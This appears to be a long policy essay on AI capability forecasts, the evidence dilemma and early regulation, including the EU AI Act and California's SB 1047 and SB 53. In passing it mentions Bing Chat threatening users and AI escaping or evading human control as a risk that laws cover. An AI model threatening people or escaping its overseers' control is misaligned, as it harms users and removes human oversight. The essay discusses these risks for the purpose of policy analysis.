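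Even people who follow these figures closely have been surprised by them. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. Within weeks METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was already much too conservative. But METR had so few very long tasks that the true value for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR had warned that its test could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and it has since added longer tasks.

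Two statistical checks suggest that the horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but barely changed the doubling time. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the same proportional increase in time can mean different increases in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

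#### Benchmarks and ordinary work

A larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on similar tasks by rewarding correct answers. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models' work "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

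Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar gap when it gave six leading models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026) estimates the size of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If METR's trend held, Naam estimates, the best models of 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure OpenAI reports for its employees' real research work, about 12 minutes. If real work simply lagged behind the benchmark, it would be about two years behind at the current doubling rate. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Some of the gap may come from tasks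 in the real-world data that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

Regulators need different measures of AI progress for different dangers. An attacker can immediately check whether a break-in worked, so progress on tasks with easily checked results is a fairly good guide to the risk of cyberattack. A long campaign to escape human control would require far more judgement in unclear situations, and the benchmark probably overstates how close models are to being able to run one.

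### The evidence dilemma

In the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues gave the name "evidence dilemma" to the choice between acting too early on thin evidence and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI sometimes improves suddenly, while research on its risks takes time. As an example of a risk that emerged suddenly, the report cites students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

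A law passed in 2023 could easily have come too early. Suppose it had required developers to test in detail whether chatbots gave instructions for making weapons. Companies would have built the tests and hired people to run them, but according to Amodei, the first serious national security problem was hacking, in 2026. A government that waited would have avoided requiring the wrong tests, but it would have had no inspectors when the hacking began.

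The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Regulators can adopt conditional rules, which take effect when a trigger is met, or require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. But a trigger is useful only if people can tell when it has been met, and a recent case suggests they may not be able to.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets the safeguards a model must have based on tests of its abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when AI capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained earlier rate and the automation of AI research is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered the policy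 alongside a new METR assessment and thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

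Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains why it might not compound. A better model does more research, which produces an even better model, but researchers also need scarce chips to run experiments. The doubling so far shows that a shortage of chips had not yet stopped this cycle, though it still could. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion in capability would follow.

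### The 2025 dispute over how much evidence to require

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that any "highly committal" policy should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in February 2025 that such a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

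They argue that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies decide what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they catch a model's openly offensive statements more often than the subtler associations it makes with different groups. And past data can't include a kind of disaster that has never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it was destroyed in 1986, and those safe flights helped engineers discount the warnings.

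Industries have exploited calls for more evidence before. Casper and colleagues quote three such calls and ask readers to guess who made them. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The three are hard to tell apart, which shows that people can use the argument to delay regulation, though some people who make it about AI may be right that the evidence is weak. Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

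Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

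They expect two objections. The first is that the measures are burdensome, and they answer that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. The second is that reporting leads to harsher laws later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that evidence is supposed to inform legislation. The second answer is convincing, but the first is less convincing for smaller developers, who have made no such promises.

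By the summer the two sides had moved closer. California's governor had commissioned an expert report on frontier AI after vetoing a bill on catastrophic risk. The final version, from June 2025, counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, as well as harms already observed. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

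The following month Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the leaders of the California group, published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in *Science*. They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but now gave equal weight to policies that generate evidence, such as testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same policies. The remaining dispute is about how strong the evidence must be before a government licenses or blocks a model.

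### A calculation

A calculation shows how the danger's arrival date, the cost of a rule and the speed of the legislature interact. Suppose the danger has a probability *r* of arriving each year, so the average wait is 1/*r* years. A rule costs society *c* a year in compliance and lost benefits. A law takes *L* years to pass. Once the danger arrives, it causes damage worth *h* a year until a law stops it, and a rule written in advance prevents a share *q* of that damage.

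A government that waits pays nothing until the danger arrives, then suffers damage for *L* years while it legislates. A government that acts early pays *c* every year from the start. After the waiting government's law takes effect, both have the same rule and the same costs, so only the period before that matters. Over that period the early rule costs *c*(1/*r* + *L*) and prevents *qhL* of damage. Acting early pays if

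*c*(1/*r* + *L*) < *qhL*.

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arriving each year, so that it arrives after five years on average, and then does 4 units of damage a year. If lawmakers wait until it arrives, passing a law takes three years, during which it does 12 units of damage. An early rule that costs 1 unit a year would cost 1 × (5 + 3) = 8 units by then and prevent 12*q*, where *q* is the share of the damage it stops. The early rule is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than two thirds, which is hard to achieve with a rule written on average five years before anyone has seen the problem.

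The required share is very sensitive to the numbers that nobody knows:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Average wait | Share the rule must prevent if damage is 4 a year | Share if damage is 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 42% | 4% |
| 20% | 5 years | 67% | 7% |
| 10% | 10 years | Cannot pay | 11% |
| 2% | 50 years | Cannot pay | 44% |

Someone who treats the 2023 survey's date of 2047 as the date of the danger is assuming about a 3% chance each year that it arrives. Someone who sees an even chance of it arriving within two years is assuming about 29%. With damage of 4 a year, the first person should reject the strict rule however well it works, while the second should accept it if it prevents a little over half the damage. If the damage is ten times greater, both might accept the rule, which means that much of the public argument about when the danger will arrive is also about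 how severe it will be.

#### Why a disclosure rule can pay

Now suppose the government passes only a disclosure rule, costing 0.1 a year. The rule prevents no damage directly, but it gives officials test results and incident reports, so they can pass the strict law one year after the danger arrives instead of three. This prevents two years of damage, or 8 units. The disclosure rule costs 0.6 over an average of six years, and starting the strict law two years sooner costs another 2. The net gain is 5.4 units even though *q* is zero.

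The result depends little on when the danger arrives. At the survey's 3% a year, the disclosure rule is still worthwhile, because its burden is small enough to keep it for decades. In the original example, the rule breaks even if it brings the strict law forward by a little over three months, far less than two full years.

It may not do even that, since legislatures can ignore good information for a long time. Disclosure works best if the government also has staff who read the reports and a draft law ready to amend. Amodei similarly described the disclosure laws Anthropic supported as policies that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future". But in June 2026, after California and New York had passed such laws, he worried that governments' latest steps were at least a year behind the technology.

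#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most important omission is irreversible harm. It models damage as building up year by year until a law stops it, which suits fraud or hacking. If the danger is a single release of an engineered pathogen, a law that comes one year after the release is almost as useless as one that comes three years after. Disclosure then helps only if reports of near misses warn the government beforehand. A strict early rule looks better in this case because it may be the only kind that can work.

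The probability is also likely to rise as models improve, and a government that could observe the rise could wait at little risk at first and tighten the rules later. But *q* probably changes too, because a rule written long before the danger will tend to fit it badly. This is the Collingridge dilemma in algebraic form. The longer the expected wait, the more an early rule costs and the less harm it is likely to prevent.

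Rules can also affect how soon the danger arrives, but the calculation takes the timing as given. A licensing requirement that slows developers delays the danger, though it might bring the danger sooner if it drives them to a country without such a requirement. A government may also not notice the danger immediately, so the danger could go unregulated for longer than it takes to write a law.

### How economists have modelled the choice

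In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, businesses in many sectors can switch to the technology, but some will be unable to switch back if it proves harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

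Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as the fear of disaster recedes. Sectors where misuse would do less damage should generally go first. Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a disaster would do more damage. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same tax on use in every sector helps, but it usually can't produce the best path of adoption because the risks differ between sectors.

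Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different assumption about how society learns. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that people discover AI's harms mainly by using it. Delay then postpones the discovery as well as the harm, so it is generally better to adopt sooner, find the problems and respond to them. The case for adopting sooner is stronger if people can stop using the system once they find a fault.

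Each assumption is realistic for some dangers. A hospital might learn that an AI program underrates chest pain in women only by comparing its advice with what happened to real patients, and it can switch the program off the same day. Nobody should learn this way whether an AI system can help build a pathogen, since the first clear result might be an outbreak. Researchers can study that danger in a laboratory before release, which is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The two models therefore imply different timing for different risks, even when the same AI system creates both. Faster learning is valuable in both models, and incident reports and outside testing would help speed it up.

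### Amodei's case against early detail

Amodei bases his objection to detailed early rules partly on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, he writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models will very likely go wrong in two ways. Requirements that turn out to matter very little may take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times. A statute is much harder to revise than a company's own policy.

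Amodei gives no records of staff time, so the 95% is an illustration. He also runs a company that such a law would bind. But he has helped write and operate one of these frameworks, which few of his critics have done, and his admission does not make Anthropic look good.

Of his two complaints, wasted effort is the less serious. It makes a rule more burdensome, but a rule can waste nearly all the effort spent on it and still be worthwhile if the rest prevents a catastrophe. Missing the main risk lowers *q*, and reducing paperwork can't make up for that. The complaint about wasted effort also applies to Casper and colleagues, who consider the extra paperwork from a registration rule practically negligible. That is plausible for one registration form, but 15 reporting duties could occupy the same few specialists who would otherwise look for risks that nobody has listed.

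A legislator can accept this reasoning and still doubt Amodei's timing, because he decided that stricter rules were justified only after his own company had built the model that provided the evidence, and a different developer might have kept quiet about it.

Another way to limit the damage from a bad early rule is to make it expire. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and funding to study whether the law works. Its example concerns a present harm. Legislators in Utah and Washington wanted companion chatbots to remind users that they were talking to a machine, in some cases every hour. Nobody knew whether the reminders would help, and people might learn to ignore them along with more important notices. An expiry date would require the legislature to review the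 results, but it would also let opponents end a useful law just by blocking its renewal.

### Preparing for harm without a date

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, limit it and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

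Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which announced their new research organization. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They chart much of the debate on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives, they say, take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the technology. Others see the obstacles and try to preserve existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence against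 AI's risks.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a defence that depends on keeping them from malicious users will probably fail at some point. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better protected against hackers, whatever tools they use. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing whether an AI system helped the customer.

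In the calculation above, resilience reduces *h*, the damage done each year. Some resilience measures are useful before any new danger arrives. Backups, for example, already help hospitals recover from ordinary ransomware attacks. If backups also cut the damage from a future AI attack by a quarter, from 4 units a year to 3, the strict early rule would have to prevent 89% of the damage to be worthwhile, up from 67%. A more resilient society can therefore wait longer for good evidence before it restricts developers.

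But resilience takes time to build. Replacing old software across a country's hospitals and power companies may take a decade, and most of that work would come too late if Amodei is right to worry about the next 6 to 12 months. Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. Backups can restore a payment system, but no comparable preparation exists for a permanent loss of human control over AI.

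## 2024 and 2025: laws written for more capable models

The European Union and three American states passed laws that also apply to models nobody has trained yet, without waiting for agreement on when more capable models would arrive. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill. The drafters all had to define future models by criteria that a company or court could check, and they used four methods, usually in combination.

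### How a law can cover a model nobody has built

A compute threshold is the easiest rule to apply, but a fixed number soon becomes outdated. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and training methods become twice as efficient every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023. A developer could then match a model trained at the threshold with half as many operations after one year and an eighth as many after three, so the law would no longer cover some models with the abilities that worried its drafters.

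Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. Amodei's 2023 figures for the number and speed of chips imply that raw computation was increasing roughly 3 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a developer training at 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in about one to two years, perhaps while still well behind the leaders. The fixed threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some ordinary ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

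Developers can also produce a more capable model without a large training run. They can let a model compute for longer while it answers, or they can train a small model on a large model's answers, which costs far less than building the large one.

Capability thresholds would avoid these problems if people could reliably measure dangerous abilities. AI companies adopted such thresholds before legislatures did, in voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a July 2024 letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) admitted that applying this policy to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities, although Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting it.

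Legislators who want a capability threshold can write the test into the law, where it will go out of date, or let developers choose their own tests, which allows them to pick easy ones. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so laws that impose duties before training still rely on thresholds for training computation.

A legislature writing a conditional rule has to decide what triggers it, what it then requires, and who judges whether a model has met the trigger. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. Such a ban restricts nobody while models are harmless, and it applies to a dangerous one without a new vote. But whether a risk is "unreasonable" is largely a matter of judgement, and the developer would have been the first to decide, after spending more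 than $100 million on training.

The last device lets officials update the law without a new act. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and can also apply the strict rules to a model below it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027, and the old one would have remained if the agency did nothing. Such powers work only if officials have the knowledge and will to use them, and developers dislike them because they make future duties harder to predict.

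SB 1047 also limited the agency's power to update which models it covered. The bill applied to a model only if its training exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million, and the agency could not change the cost requirement, which only rose with inflation. If better methods had let someone train a dangerous model for $20 million in 2029, the model would have been exempt however low the agency set the compute threshold.

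### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. Sorting by use suited programs sold to do one job, but a general-purpose model has no single use. A company that built hiring software on someone else's model would have been responsible for a system whose training it could not inspect.

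EU governments added a provision on general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed more extensive duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise reached the following month requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and give information to companies that build on it, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

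The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Developers must notify the Commission when they reach this threshold, though they can argue that their model is an exception. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold, so the strict duties covered the kind of model already on sale as well as future ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

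The Act therefore covers both present harms and risks from future capabilities, and in places the two sets of rules support each other. If hiring software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the company that sells it may not be able to find out why without knowing how the underlying model was built. The duty to pass on documentation gives the company a right to some of that information.

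#### Which duties came late

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule a year later. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which cover systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

Cooley, a law firm, describes the amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026:

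| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement by the EU's AI Office | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU postponed protection for job applicants and borrowers while keeping to its timetable for the most powerful models, which gives a case to the critics who fear distraction. The main reason for the delay, however, was that the technical standards companies needed to prove compliance were not ready, and nobody has shown that work on frontier models held them up. Only a few companies build the largest models, so one code of practice could serve them all. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of organizations in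 very different fields, and fairness in marking exams differs from fairness in lending. The EU took longer to regulate some well-documented harms than some expected ones because so many more organizations could cause them.

Other protections against present harm did advance. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and users of new systems have had to label deepfakes. The amendments also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a developer that never intended this use if such images were a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

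The EU adopted these amendments seven months after the Commission proposed them, whereas the original Act had taken more than three years. This supports legislating early even if the first version is flawed, because amending a law can be much quicker than writing one. But the amendment process also let industry and governments reopen deadlines they had already accepted.

The amendments put more of the oversight of present and future risks in one institution. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises both the model and the product, except in fields such as policing and banking, where national authorities keep the main role. Staff who examine a model's dangerous abilities can therefore also see how it affects ordinary customers. This is one of the clearest tests so far of the claim that the same institutions can handle both kinds of risk,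 but the office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### SB 1047, California's attempt at binding rules

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some models that other developers made by further training a covered model.

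Before training began, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. It then had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

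The developer had to complete the assessment before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, even for internal work such as writing its own software. This provision would have mattered more by 2026, because a model can now have large effects before it is released to customers.

The bill targeted future risks and left present harms, such as biased hiring, ordinary fraud and faulty medical advice, to other laws.

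#### What the companies wanted

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should manage risks to national security because it had the expertise. OpenAI (2024) accepted that states could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, so it wanted different levels of government to handle present and future risks.

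OpenAI's call for federal rules was consistent with Altman's request in 2023. But the three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported dealt with backing for the US AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers and AI education. None would have created the licensing agency that Altman had requested 15 months earlier.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The Markup (2024) found that the large companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections and focused on testing and other safety requirements. Musk supported the bill but called the decision a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024).

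#### Anthropic's two letters

In its July letter, signed by its policy lead Hank Dempsey, Anthropic refused to support the bill unless legislators changed it. The company objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones.

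Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not decide its contents. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic compared AI with a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. A court would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which could not have prevented that use, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help and therefore has a duty to try.

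The threat of liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. An engineered pandemic could do far more damage than any developer could compensate, and the threat adds no deterrence once the damages exceed what would bankrupt the company. Liability also comes too late for irreversible harms, which are a large part of the case for acting early. Anthropic would still have let the state intervene against imminent catastrophic risks. But officials would have had to learn of those risks first, and Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed agency that would have been responsible for understanding frontier models.

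Legislators met Anthropic roughly halfway:

| Issue | Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after a catastrophe | Courts consider the quality of the protocol | Largely adopted |
| New agency | Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but some powers moved to another state agency |
| Enforcement before harm | Only for protocol failures, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Narrowed, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
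| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Compute threshold | The agency may raise it | The agency may set a new figure from 2027 |

Anthropic's request about the threshold shows that it worried more about the law covering too many models than too few. It wanted the threshold to move only upwards, so that the law would cover fewer models as people learned more. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the opposite.

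Amodei himself signed the second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. The company warned that serious misuse in areas such as hacking and biology might be possible in as little as one to three years, and suggested that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Claude Mythos Preview followed 20 months after the letter, and Amodei called for binding regulation after 22 months, so his change of position in 2026 came close to the early end of his timetable.

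In his letter, Amodei also pointed out a weakness in the disclosure laws he later supported. If a law required only transparency, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives, such as liability or insurance rules. He also asked California to keep a "laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not use the bill for unrelated goals. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not want the bill to govern present harms.

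### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

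He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Regulating systems by how they are used is roughly the EU's approach to high-risk uses. It works well for loans and exam marking but less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because the same model that drafts a routine email may be able to write an attack on a power grid. Preventing that attack requires regulating the model, however it is usually used.

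Newsom's two complaints also support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the bill covered too few models, but his remark about basic functions implies that it covered too much. A capability threshold would address both complaints better than a compute threshold, but it would have needed tests that were still immature. Newsom called adaptability critical but did not mention that the bill let a state agency revise the compute threshold.

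Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, so California passed laws on many present harms in the same month that he vetoed its main bill on future ones. On the day of the veto, he also recruited outside experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work shaped the next bill.

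### Altman's change of position

Altman testified before the US Senate again on 8 May 2025, two years after asking it to create a licensing agency. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how harmful it would be for the US to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, but the licence Altman had requested in 2023 was also a form of prior approval.

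According to Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing (2025), Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient, and Altman said no, because "some policy is good". He added that he had become "more afraid" of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He was nervous about governments setting standards too early, but comfortable with a public body adopting standards that the industry had developed.

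He gave Europe as one example, saying OpenAI's new features often arrived late there because of a long process before release. The AI Act can explain only a small part of that delay, since its duties on general-purpose models did not begin until three months after the hearing. Privacy and competition law probably explain more of it.

His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), makes it harder to explain the change as a response to lower risk. In it, he expected artificial general intelligence before the end of President Trump's term in January 2029, and loosely defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The usual argument for early regulation implies that a nearer date is a reason to prepare faster. Altman instead asked for chips, energy and data centres, and did not ask for licences or compulsory audits. He argued that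 if rules held American companies back, the rest of the world would adopt someone else's products.

The politics had also changed. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) points out that a different party was now in power, and Cruz had opened the hearing by attacking European-style rules. The testimony doesn't show whether Altman had changed his mind or adapted to his audience. By September 2026 he was more favourable to outside scrutiny again. The US government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, though the review was voluntary, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quoted him saying that close work with government safety institutes would become more important.

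### The attempt to ban state AI laws

Two weeks after the hearing, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Microsoft and Meta treated the measure as a top priority, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably comply with 50 different sets of rules.

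Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. He called the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws understandable, but the ban "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He argued that it would prevent states from acting without providing a national plan. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

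His argument is the Collingridge dilemma applied to deregulation. A ten-year ban makes sense only if nothing learned in that time should change the law, which is a bolder forecast than most early regulation requires. Congress could have repealed the ban, but only by acting quickly on AI, and states had stepped in partly because Congress was slow.

Senators first tried to save the ban by weakening it. According to PBS, they tied it to federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure, so that only states that held back on regulating AI could receive the money. A late compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and country musicians from harmful AI tools. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then abandoned the compromise and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to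 remove it on 1 July 2025.

The margin exaggerates the agreement, because many senators who had favoured the ban voted to remove it once it had no chance. After the vote, Cantwell spoke of state laws against robocalls and deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn's state had a law protecting singers' voices from imitation. These laws address present harms, whereas Amodei was mainly worried about more powerful systems. People with quite different fears had blocked the same measure, much as Stix and Maas had recommended. But because they did it by defending the states' freedom to act, they did not have to agree on what the states should do.

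### Three states require disclosure

That month Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced in January 2025, to follow the recommendations of Newsom's experts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that their report, which emphasized transparency and reporting, gave him the opportunity. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

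SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped SB 1047's strictest requirements. It does not require developers to hire an auditor, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk or be able to shut a model down. They must publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

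Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the dangers covered, which include help with weapons of mass destruction, certain cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for these risks, so in effect each company decides where its own thresholds lie. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework, which is the problem Amodei had described to Newsom. The law does make a company's promises enforceable, unlike the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

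The revenue test is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a model far above the compute threshold without having to publish a safety framework, because it has almost no revenue.

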